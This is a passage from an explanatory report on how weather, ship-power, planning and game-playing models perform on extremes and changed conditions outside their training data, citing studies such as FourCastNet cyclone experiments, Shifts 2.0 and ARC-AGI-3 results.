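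The physics-based ensemble failed here because its members were too similar to one another, especially on the warm side, which made its range of outcomes too narrow. The cause was not that its equations stopped working above a record. A model that can extrapolate may still underestimate the chance of an extreme.

These results also depend on which estimate of the weather is treated as true. Measured against the same thresholds, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned ensembles lost most of their clear advantage when Wessel and colleagues evaluated them against ERA5. When the researchers used readings from 5,778 weather stations instead, the learned ensembles again did better. About half the station records exceeded the forecasts of every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the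 physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind, using a score that combines the probability of a record with its severity. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. For wind, three of the four scored 16–19% better, but GenCast-mini, a lightweight model, scored 29% worse.

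For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage grew as the researchers raised the threshold further above the old records. This is weaker evidence against a cap than it looks, because only 28 readings passed the highest threshold, and neighbouring readings may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the advantage also came from days without such extreme heat, which the physics-based ensemble predicted about eight times too often. On the 28 readings themselves, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. The evidence is stronger for cold, where all four learned ensembles beat the physics-based one on the 203 most extreme readings in forecasts made two days ahead.

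Newer learned ensembles have overtaken the leading physics-based ensemble on many measures of how well they forecast record temperatures, at least in 2022. Wessel and colleagues do not claim that this rules out a problem with extrapolation. Both studies define records locally, so weather that breaks a record in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data.

### The Dubai rain and the missing cyclones

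The heavy rain in Dubai in 2024 was about twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, forecast it up to eight days ahead. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) explains that a learned model may succeed when similar events have happened elsewhere. Researchers call this transfer between regions translocation.

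Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the training data contains no similar events anywhere. They trained FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Some versions left out every moment when a tropical cyclone was roughly Category 3 or stronger, which the researchers identified by a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres.

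The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting parameters, making 25 models. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which they defined as storms with a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5.

| Missing from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, with no strong cyclones removed | About as good as with full data |
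| Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics (also 25%) | Barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Pacific storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Atlantic storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

The second row shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure in the third. The models in the third row trained on Category 1 and 2 storms and forecast such storms about as well as the others. But when a storm in their forecasts approached 988 hPa, the strongest intensity in their tropical training data, its intensification slowed sharply. When a forecast started from a stronger storm, the models predicted that it would weaken.

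For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, these models forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no indication that the forecast was wrong. They scored as well on ordinary global weather as models trained on the full data, so an evaluation based only on average scores would have missed the failure.

This is much stronger evidence of a cap than the straight-line errors on records, because Sun and colleagues changed only the training data. The models trained on the full data had the same design and the same goal of minimising average error. They also underestimated the storms somewhat, but they had no comparable cap at 988 hPa.

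The training data of the models that failed still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures well below 988 hPa, so the low pressure values themselves were not new. But temperature contrasts between air masses drive those storms, while tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released as water vapour condenses. Winds also rise markedly as pressure falls in the tropics, whereas low pressure in the middle latitudes often occurs with light winds. The models did not learn how a tropical cyclone intensifies from examples of deep mid-latitude storms.

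A strong Atlantic cyclone, by contrast, works much like a Pacific one, with a similar relationship between wind and pressure. That is probably why learning carried over between oceans. Sun and colleagues found the transfer surprising because the inputs implicitly contain information about location, so a network could have learned to predict strong storms in only one ocean. The transfer was partial, since the models trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as those trained on the full data for only 3 of the 13 Pacific storms. They may have done worse on the others because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

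The experiment covered only one learned model, FourCastNet, which is older than the ensembles in the October studies, and only one type of extreme weather, tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same problem because those models learn in a similar way. They also suggest that some other extremes may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

### Learned models in the 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

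Learned models have forecast cyclone tracks very well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one. The learned model FGN gave more probability to the storm's actual position than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. However, FGN and another learned model, GenCast, underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%.

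Hurricane track forecasts were also strong in the official verification for 2025, when the Atlantic season included three Category 5 hurricanes. According to ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center's report ranked Google DeepMind's model first for track. A summary of the same report by CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, says the centre's own track forecasts beat their 2020–2024 average at every lead time, but its intensity forecasts did worse in a difficult season.

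Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's model gave the best hurricane intensity forecasts for most lead times in 2025, ahead of the centre's official forecast. The American and European global physics-based models were the least skilful because they do not capture the fine detail that determines a hurricane's strength. These results conflict less with Chalumeau and colleagues' than they seem to, because that study compared the strongest winds in the models' gridded output with ECMWF's gridded analysis, not with the reported wind speeds of real storms.

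Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives unofficial figures for 2026, up to 6 September, from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. In these figures, Google DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, and beat the centre's own forecasts.

Good track forecasts are weak evidence that a model can extrapolate, because large-scale winds steer a cyclone and those winds are not rare. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted tracks about as well as the models trained on the full data. Intensity is a harder test, but the usual training data include strong cyclones from earlier years. The recent seasons therefore show that learned models can forecast dangerous storms of a familiar kind, which is valuable, but not that they could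 forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data.

### Simulated extremes in the training data

Developers often handle rare events by giving them more weight in training, but this cannot help with events that are absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues propose adding simulated extremes to that data. A physics-based model can generate heatwaves and storms that are possible but have never been observed. In ensemble boosting, one such method, researchers take a simulation that is heading towards an extreme, restart it many times with tiny changes, and look for the most severe results.

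As evidence that this could work, Zhang and colleagues point out that FourCastNet forecasts cyclones much better when its training data include strong ones. That result comes from an experiment by Sun and colleagues, who took the added storms from ERA5. It shows that relevant examples help, but not that simulated ones would help as much. Errors in a weather simulator could carry over to the trained model, as they did with simulated radar images of vehicles.

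Sun and colleagues also warn that placing an artificial cyclone in a realistic global weather pattern could lead to unphysical forecasts. Another learned model could generate the storms with little computation, but they note that such models had not been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data. They prefer to use a fast learned model to predict which simulations are heading towards an extreme, then run those cases in full with a physics-based model.

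### Adding physics to learned models, and learning to physics

Another proposal is to make a learned model obey a physical law. Strong winds around a cyclone, for example, should be close to gradient-wind balance:

g × dZ/dr = V²/r + f × V

On the left, g is gravity and dZ/dr is how steeply the height of a surface of equal pressure rises with distance r from the centre. On the right, V is the wind speed and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The cyclones in ERA5 satisfied this equation, but FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data had included strong cyclones. Since the full-data models forecast intensification fairly well despite violating it, Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing the equation would be enough to fix the models that failed.

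Hybrid models combine the two approaches more closely. NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air movements with physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes. Wessel and colleagues tested its forecasts of 2020 temperatures roughly 1.5 kilometres above sea level. It beat the physics-based ensemble at most levels of extreme heat, but they found no statistically significant difference for records.

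Wessel and colleagues improved forecasts of records with a simpler hybrid, a statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble fitted using its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. In 2022, the corrected ensemble's Brier score for heat records three days ahead was 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's. The share of records that exceeded every member's forecast fell from 39–45% to 9–16%, about the same as for the learned ensembles. However, the correction also made the ensemble predict records too often.

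Hybrids can also use a learned model to supply information to a physics-based one. WRF, a physics-based model for a limited region, needs a global forecast for the weather arriving at the region's edges. According to the review of forecast comparisons, Xu and colleagues used Pangu-Weather's forecast instead of the American global model's for the floods in northern China in July 2023. This extended useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain from 3 to 8.5 days ahead, which is a large gain, though from a single event.

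Encoded physics does not guarantee better forecasts. The uncorrected physics-based ensemble missed many heat records, and encoded physics also did worse on real data in a comparison of models that predict a ship's engine power. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned weather models in parallel. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center already consult both. According to the National Weather Service, they tested the new learned models with partners before using them for operational decisions, and began using them as guidance during the 2025 season.

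## Predicting a ship's engine power with a symbolic model and with neural networks

Rankings of weather models changed with the estimate of the weather that researchers treated as true. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) avoids part of this problem in its study of ship engines by calculating some of the correct answers. It compares three kinds of neural network with a "symbolic" model that has known physics built in. The symbolic model had the smallest error on evenly mixed simulated conditions, which include many rare combinations, but the largest error on a real ship in strong winds.

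### What the models predict

The task is to predict shaft power, the power the engine delivers to the propeller. The inputs are the ship's speed through the water, its draft (how deep the hull sits), wind, currents, waves, and the time since the hull's last cleaning in dry dock. The data came from one merchant ship, whose sensors took a reading every minute.

Shipping companies use power predictions to choose routes and speeds and to decide how much fuel to load. If a model underestimates the power needed, a planner may order a speed that pushes the engine into an unsafe range, or the ship may run out of fuel in mid-ocean. Route planning also makes rare errors more likely to matter, because the planning program searches all feasible speeds and routes for the cheapest and so tends to find conditions for which the model wrongly predicts low power. An attacker who searches for inputs that a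 detector misses makes rare errors matter more in much the same way.

### Familiar, shifted and evenly mixed conditions

The researchers trained the models on 530,706 readings from the first 39 months after a dry-dock cleaning, all in winds below 19 knots. They held back 47,227 similar readings as a familiar test. The shifted test used the same number of readings from the final 18 months, in winds of 19 to 40 knots. Nobody cleaned the hull in that time or in the first 39 months, so barnacles and slime could build up. The shifted test combines later dates with stronger winds, so it cannot separate their effects.

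The team also made a synthetic version of the data, which kept the ship's recorded conditions but replaced the measured power with the output of a physics model. The model balances the propeller's thrust against resistance from water, wind, waves and growth on the hull. The team then added random noise to imitate imperfect sensors.

The team also used the physics model to calculate the power for about 2.5 million invented conditions, drawing each input evenly and independently from a fixed range, such as 5 to 23 knots for speed and 0 to 6 metres for wave height. Ships rarely sail fast in storms, so a network trained on a real log may learn to associate storms with low power. In the invented data, high speeds are as common in storms as in calm weather, though some combinations could never occur at sea.

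### The ranking reverses

The symbolic model belongs to DeepSea, the company that supplied the data. It is a neural network with known relationships built in, such as power rising with the cube of speed, and the rest learned from data, so it is a hybrid under this report's definitions. The three purely learned networks were an ordinary one, a "dropout" network that switches off units at random, and a "variational" network that draws its parameters from fitted probability distributions.

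The table gives the root mean square error in kilowatts. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count heavily. Each figure is an average over ten trained copies.

| Model | Synthetic, familiar | Synthetic, shifted | Synthetic, evenly mixed | Real, familiar | Real, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1,084 | 1,116 | 1,487 | 1,296 | 1,985 |
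| Dropout network | 1,078 | 1,122 | 1,526 | 1,271 | 1,954 |
| Variational network | 1,072 | 1,109 | 1,458 | 1,255 | 1,916 |
| Symbolic model | 1,120 | 1,137 | 1,213 | 1,403 | 2,366 |

The symbolic model's error was 17–21% lower than the networks' on the evenly mixed set but 19–23% higher on the real shifted data. Its copies varied a good deal on the shifted data, with a standard deviation of 304 kW, but averaging all ten copies' predictions left the gap about the same.

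The comparison also depends on how error is measured. As a percentage of the true power, the symbolic model's average error on the evenly mixed set was 27.5%, compared with about 24% for the networks. The symbolic model probably did better than the networks at high power, where errors are large in kilowatts, and worse at low power, where even a small error is a large percentage.

The synthetic test may also favour the symbolic model, because the correct answers came from equations similar to the relationships in the model. Outsiders cannot check how similar they are, since the model is proprietary. The data came from only one ship, so it is uncertain whether the ranking would hold for a slower tanker or a ship with a different hull.

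### Why built-in physics helped in one test and not the other

In the synthetic data, power depends only on the inputs and noise. A correct built-in relationship between speed and power therefore remains useful for combinations of inputs missing from the log. The networks had to learn the separate effects of speed and weather from a log in which the two were correlated.

On a real ship, power also depends on unmeasured factors, including water temperature, salinity and parts of the sea state, and sensors drift. Malinin and colleagues attribute the symbolic model's poor results on real data to its limited flexibility. A network with fewer built-in constraints can partly compensate for a missing factor by using other inputs that correlate with it.

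This explanation fits the symbolic model's larger error in familiar real conditions, where unmeasured factors also matter, but the researchers did not test it by adding or removing individual factors. The large gap appeared only in the most unfamiliar conditions. On a milder shifted set, with winds of 19 to 26 knots and less time since training, the symbolic model's error was only 7–8% higher than the networks'. Public access to the official test data is restricted, so *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) used this milder set to test a newer learning method.

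### A cube law and a straight line

A made-up ship shows the two kinds of error separately. Suppose that its true power, in arbitrary units, is the cube of its speed v in knots. One engineer writes down the cube law. Another has readings at 10, 12 and 14 knots and fits a straight line to them:

predicted power = 436 × v − 3,408

| Speed (knots) | True power | Straight line | Error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
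| 10 | 1,000 | 952 | 5% too low |
| 12 | 1,728 | 1,824 | 6% too high |
| 14 | 2,744 | 2,696 | 2% too low |
| 20 | 8,000 | 5,312 | 34% too low |

The line is within 6% at speeds where there are readings, but at 20 knots it underestimates the power by a third. At 5 knots it predicts −1,228, which would mean that the ship generates power. A program looking for the speed that needs the least power would therefore choose 5 knots. The cube law is right at every speed, just as the equations in a weather model still apply above a record temperature.

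Now suppose that growth on the hull adds 20% to the power needed, which is a realistic amount. *Physics-guided machine learning for ship biofouling assessment in support of maritime decarbonization* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 237 dry-dockings which found that growth could add 10–40% to a ship's resistance. The cube law does not include growth, so its predictions are now about 17% too low at every speed. If the second engineer refits the line to recent readings, its predictions are again within 6% between 10 and 14 knots, but still 34% too low at 20 knots.

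Hull growth is a case of concept drift, and cleaning the hull suddenly reverses it. After a cleaning, the refitted line predicts too much power until somebody refits it again. Malinin and colleagues did not refit their networks during the test period, and the networks could estimate growth only from the time since the last cleaning.

The first engineer could also multiply the cube law by a constant fitted to recent readings. The constant would be 1.2, which would also correct the prediction at 20 knots. This works only because the growth in the example raises power by the same percentage at every speed. If the missing factor were a current or a faulty speed sensor, the corrected law could fit the recent readings and still be wrong at 20 knots.

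### Models that flag their doubtful answers

Each model in the study produced a predicted power and a standard deviation, which expresses how far off the prediction may be. The researchers also combined ten copies of each model into an ensemble and used disagreement among the copies as a sign of unfamiliar conditions:

total variance = average of the copies' stated variances + variance of their predictions

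Suppose three copies predict 9,900, 10,000 and 10,100 kW in ordinary weather, each with a standard deviation of 500 kW. The total standard deviation is 507 kW. At high speed in a storm, the copies predict 7,000, 10,000 and 13,000 kW, again each with a standard deviation of 500 kW. The total rises to 2,500 kW, entirely because the predictions are further apart.

The researchers used an error-retention curve to measure whether uncertainty was high where errors were large. They replaced predictions with the correct answers a few at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and recalculated the average squared error at each step. The area under the curve is small when a model's errors are small or when its most uncertain predictions are the ones with the largest errors.

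For example, model A is wrong by 2 megawatts on each of four predictions. Model B is wrong by 1 megawatt on three and by 5 on the fourth, which is its most uncertain prediction. B starts with the larger average squared error, 7 compared with A's 4. Once the correct answer replaces each model's most uncertain prediction, B's error falls to 0.75 and A's only to 3. The area under the whole curve is 1.25 for B and 2 for A.

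Similarly, on the evenly mixed synthetic set, the ensemble of ordinary networks had a larger error than the symbolic ensemble (1,427 kW against 1,204 kW) but a slightly smaller area (4.20 against 4.41, in units of 100,000 square kilowatts). The variational ensemble's area was also smaller than the symbolic ensemble's, at 4.32, but the dropout ensemble's was larger, at 4.97. On the real data, with familiar and shifted data combined, the three neural ensembles had areas between 9.1 and 9.5, and the symbolic ensemble had an area of 13.6.

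Researchers in these areas assume that somebody can supply the exact answer whenever a model's prediction is uncertain. An analyst can examine a suspicious file, but nobody can look up in advance how much power a ship will need in a storm. A planner could instead load extra fuel or avoid the conditions where the prediction is uncertain. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a route-planning program should use the uncertainty, and they did not test whether doing so would prevent bad decisions.

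### Ship models since 2025

More recent studies have mostly tried to combine physical formulas with learning. *Physics-guided Neural Network-based Shaft Power Prediction for Vessels* (Altan, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) penalised a neural network during training for disagreeing with formulas for water, wind and wave resistance. The study tested the network on later data from four cargo ships and compared it with an ordinary network and with the formulas alone. The table gives the average percentage error.

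| Ship | Formulas | Neural network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.3% | 15.8% | 14.5% |
| B | 29.0% | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| C | 36.3% | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| D | 23.3% | 17.0% | 16.2% |

The formulas had no term for hull growth. All four ships went into dry dock during the training period, so the researchers fitted the formulas' constants to data from both fouled and clean hulls. The networks had the number of days since the last cleaning as an input. Altan and colleagues think formulas may be accurate enough when there is little growth.

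The hybrid outperformed the ordinary network by about one percentage point, less than the typical variation between training runs. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength by its results on the test data, which favours the hybrid.

To account for growth on the hull, Lang and colleagues trained a model on simulated data for a clean ship in calm water, then updated it with successive periods of real data from two chemical tankers. They report that the model tracked both the gradual loss of performance and the recovery after cleaning more accurately than the international standard, ISO 19030. The standard is a written procedure that corrects for wind but not for waves, so the effect of rough seas can look like hull growth in its results. Any such comparison is indirect, because nobody can measure a hull's resistance directly at sea.

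Another design starts from a physical curve and learns only the difference between it and the measurements. For the made-up ship with the fouled hull, an engineer could keep the original cube law and fit a straight line to its shortfall at 10, 12 and 14 knots. Their sum predicts a power of 9,062 at 20 knots, where the true power is 9,600. This is 6% too low, compared with 17% for the cube law alone and 34% for the line refitted directly to the power measurements.

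Bourchas and Papalambrou (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction*, added a curve from a ship's sea trials, the test runs that measure its power in calm water, to three learned models. The error on ordinary test data rose slightly for all three, for example from 195 to 208 kW for a model made of decision trees. At speeds with no training data, the tree model without the curve often predicted that power would level off or even fall as the ship went faster, while the version with the curve predicted that power would keep rising.

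The hybrid's curves are more physically plausible, but the researchers had no measurements at those speeds to show that the curves were more accurate. They also split five months of readings at random, so the ordinary test contained conditions very close to those in the training data. The review *Estimation and Optimization of Ship Fuel Consumption in Maritime* (2026) warns that designs like this depend on the quality of the physical model.

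Physics-guided training does not remove the problem of rare combinations either. In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Vessel Shaft Power and Fuel Consumption Prediction* (Mohammed, Marijan and Maressa, 2026), a hybrid network had the lowest shaft-power errors on all five cargo ships in the main test. The network was then tested on fuel use during two rough voyages. It overestimated fuel use by about 6% on average for a ship that slowed down as the waves grew. For a ship that kept a nearly constant speed through high waves, it overestimated by 22%, compared with 12% for a traditional model.

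## Planning and game tasks whose names or rules are changed

Planning puzzles and computer games have complete written rules, so researchers can change one part, keep the rest, and tell exactly what a model has missed. This is harder with a real ship's engine power, because nobody can list everything that affects it. If researchers change only the names, a knowledge-based planner performs exactly as before. Language models do worse with the new names, although by 2026 the best of them lost very little. Changing the rules is a bigger problem for the planner, because its written description of the world is then false.

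### A planner with three blocks

Blocksworld is a traditional test puzzle for planning programs. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The planner starts with a list of the facts that are currently true, called the state, and a description of each action. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) gives the usual definition of an action as having preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are true after it.

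| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Put x on the table | x is on y; nothing is on x | x is on the table; nothing is on y |
| Put x on y | x is on the table; nothing is on x; nothing is on y | x is on y |

At the start, only two actions are possible: putting C on the table and putting B on C. A simple planner tries both. If it puts B on C, it can only take B off again, which leads back to the start, so it abandons that branch. If it puts C on the table, six actions become possible. One of them is to put B on C, after which the planner can put A on B to complete a three-step plan and reach the goal.

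Ten blocks can form 58,941,091 arrangements. Planners for larger problems therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and try the most promising branches first. They calculate these estimates from the action descriptions too.

If each name is replaced with its own random string everywhere it appears, so that "table" becomes "xqv" and "put" becomes "wolm", the planner still finds the same three steps under new names. It only checks whether the strings in a precondition match those in the state, so the same actions are possible in the same states.

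A wrong description does much more harm. Suppose the description of the second action mistakenly omits the condition that nothing is on x. The planner now finds a shorter plan: put B on C, then put A on B. The second step is impossible because A is at the bottom of the stack it would be placed on. The search can't detect this, and a program that checks the plan against the same description will accept it. A search for short plans also tends to find plans that depend on such mistakes, much as a search for low power led the made-up ship's planner to choose 5 knots.

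### Language models and scrambled names

A language model can read the same description as text and write a plan without a separate search program. Familiar names may help it, because its training text contains much about stacking blocks and driving trucks between cities. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested how much models relied on familiar names by changing them. In their 2023 study, GPT-4 produced valid plans for about 12% of tasks on average. In 2024 they found that o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, solved 97.8% of small Blocksworld problems but only 52.8% once the names had changed.

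Those problems had at most five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used problems with up to 477 blocks, and some plans were longer than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight puzzles, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Each model had one attempt per task, and a separate program checked its plan. The planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They had 30 minutes per task.

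| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | none |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | none |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | none |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

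Valmeekam and Kambhampati's finding was right for the models they tested, but it no longer holds for the best ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners when the names were ordinary, and only three fewer than Scorpion Maidu when the names were random. How it compared with the planners varied by domain. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, a puzzle about collecting tools, where the planners solved between 15 and 38. In Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary vehicles, it solved 16 and the planners solved between 28 and 34.

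A model can still recognise a puzzle after its names are replaced with random ones. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight scrambled puzzles from their structure, including the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never identified the other four. It lost 7 of 104 solved tasks on the puzzles it recognised and 7 of 141 on those it did not. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost far more on the puzzles it did not recognise. These results do not suggest that the model was merely recalling familiar puzzles, though the numbers are small and each task had only one attempt.

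The two kinds of system also fail differently. A planner that runs out of time returns no plan, so the user knows it has failed. A language model may return a complete plan with an impossible step in the middle, and the failure goes unnoticed unless somebody checks the plan. Corrêa and colleagues had a program to check plans, but it relies on the action descriptions being correct. They also point out that the planners run on one processor core and often finish within seconds, while the language models need large clusters of graphics chips.

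### Changing the physics without warning

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which began in 2019, dealt with changes to the rules themselves, which renaming leaves intact. Its researchers built agents, programs that choose a series of actions, designed to keep working when a familiar environment changed without warning.

One of the agents was HYDRA, which Shiwali Mohan and colleagues described in 2023. It plans with a written model of its environment, including equations of motion, and compares the model's predictions with what happens. When the differences become unusually large, it searches for a small change to the model that explains the observations. In a related study, the same team tested this method on balancing a pole on a moving cart and reported that it adapted very quickly to some kinds of change.

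A made-up game shows how such a repair works. An agent launches a ball at 45° and 20 metres a second, and predicts where it will land from the speed v and gravity g:

landing distance = v²/g

predicted, with g = 10: 20²/10 = 40 metres

observed: 32 metres

The agent's predictions are normally right to within half a metre, so an error of 8 metres is a clear sign that something has changed. The agent raises g in steps of 0.5 and recalculates the distance each time. At 12.5 the formula gives 32 metres. Correcting g after this one throw improves the agent's aim at every distance.

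Deep reinforcement learning, the main data-driven alternative, adjusts a neural network by trial and error until the network's actions earn high scores. A network that had learned to throw the ball would probably have no single parameter for gravity, so further training would have to adjust many parameters together. Each throw would also provide evidence about only one distance. The network would probably need many more throws to recover, unless its earlier training had included games with different gravity.

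The model-based agent can still choose the wrong repair. The ball would also have landed at 32 metres if gravity had stayed at 10 and the launcher had weakened to 17.9 metres a second. An agent that records only landing points cannot distinguish the two explanations, but one that also records flight time can, because the ball stays in the air for 2.3 seconds under stronger gravity and 2.5 seconds with a weaker launcher. Both repairs lead to the same aim on level ground, but the wrong one would make the agent mistime a throw at a moving target.

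A change is worse when the model cannot represent it. If the game adds wind and the formula has no term for it, the agent may adjust gravity until the formula fits its latest throw, and then miss when it throws in another direction. The corrected cube law for ships had the same limit when the missing factor was a current. Someone has to decide in advance which parts of a model an agent may change, and that written knowledge can also have gaps.

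### A new deck of cards

A hybrid system's inputs can also change in appearance while the rules stay the same. In *FFNSL*, Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021) tested this with a card game. Four players each play a card, and the highest card in the first player's suit wins. A neural network trained on pictures of a standard deck identifies the cards. A second program, ILASP, then uses examples with the winner marked to learn a logical rule for who wins. People supply some background knowledge, such as the order of the ranks.

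ILASP allows for the possibility that the network has misread a card. It looks for the rule with the lowest cost:

cost = length of the rule + penalties for the examples it does not fit

The penalty for an example is 100 times the network's lowest confidence in any of the four cards, plus 1. If the confidences are 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94, the penalty is 100 × 0.80 + 1 = 81. An example with a low-confidence card therefore has less influence on the rule.

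The researchers replaced some of the pictures with cards from other decks. They compared their hybrid with systems that used the same card-reading network but learned to predict the winner with a second neural network or a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. All the systems received the same misreadings, so differences in their scores came from how they learned the rule. On this and three other tasks, the hybrid learned more accurate rules from the altered pictures, even when the other systems had considerably more training data. When the test pictures were changed too, the hybrid outperformed systems trained on the same amount of data until about 80% of the test set was altered.

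Even with a correct rule, the hybrid can name the wrong winner if the network misreads the cards. If the network reads each card in a strange deck correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will read all four correctly in only 24% of rounds (0.7⁴). The hybrid may still name the right winner in other rounds if the misread cards don't affect the result. The penalties also depend on the network's confidence, which can be high even when it misreads unfamiliar pictures. Cunnington and colleagues therefore also tried a network built to be less confident about pictures unlike its training data.

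The new deck changed only the input to a familiar rule. If the players introduced a trump suit, the network would still read every card correctly, but the learned rule would often give the wrong winner. Because the rule is written as logic, a person could at least read it and see that it does not cover trumps.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, goes further by withholding the rules. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, press an undo key and click on a cell, but is not told what these actions do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's description of the test, each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that shows how the game works. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols so that players would need only basic ideas such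 as objects, collisions and gravity.

The score depends on how quickly a player works the game out. According to *Schema* (2026), an agent earns credit for each level it completes, and later levels are worth more. The formula compares the number of actions h that people typically needed with the number a that the agent used:

credit for a level = level number × (h/a)²

Credit for being faster than people is capped. Each level is weighted by its number, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. An agent that completes only the first three levels, at human speed, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. If it takes twice as many actions as people, it earns a quarter of the credit for each level, and its score falls to 7%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent learned the rules slowly rather than not at all.

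Human testers have solved every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, because some people give up or take longer than others.

At ARC-AGI-3's release in March, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game, before bonuses.

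The games are hard partly because a player has to discover the rules before planning with them. In one game from *DiG-bench* (2026), a related collection of text games, Google's Gemini completed seven of the eight levels when it was given the rules and two when it was not. This is only one game, and the run without the rules was also shorter, but the gap suggests that discovering the rules was a larger obstacle than planning.

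### Agents that write and revise their own rules

GPT-6 Astra worked out how games functioned partly by writing down their rules. ARC Prize found that the model's notes described each game in a compact code, with the positions of objects, the effect of each control and sequences of actions to take. The notes resemble a planner's description of states and actions, except that a learned system wrote them during the game.

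In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route. It then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. HYDRA uses the same cycle of prediction, comparison and repair, but it could only choose among repairs its designers had listed in advance, whereas Astra could add new kinds of rules.

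*Memento 3* (2026) makes this cycle explicit. Its agent keeps a rulebook and revises it when a later level brings new mechanics. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one wrong prediction is enough to reject a candidate set of rules. The remaining candidates keep their relative odds. If three candidates start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the first makes a wrong prediction, the other two rise to 60% and 40%. If all three were wrong, the agent would need to think of a fourth. In the real world, where sensors are noisy, one surprising observation is much weaker evidence against a rule.

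These agents can also take the start of a new level as a hint to check for new rules, whereas HYDRA had no such hint when gravity changed in the middle of a familiar game.

### Why the harness matters

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, shows it each new screen and controls what information it keeps. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses old material when the record grows too long.

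OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and old material was condensed. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single screen takes up 4,096 characters at one character per cell, so the record could hold at most 42 screens.

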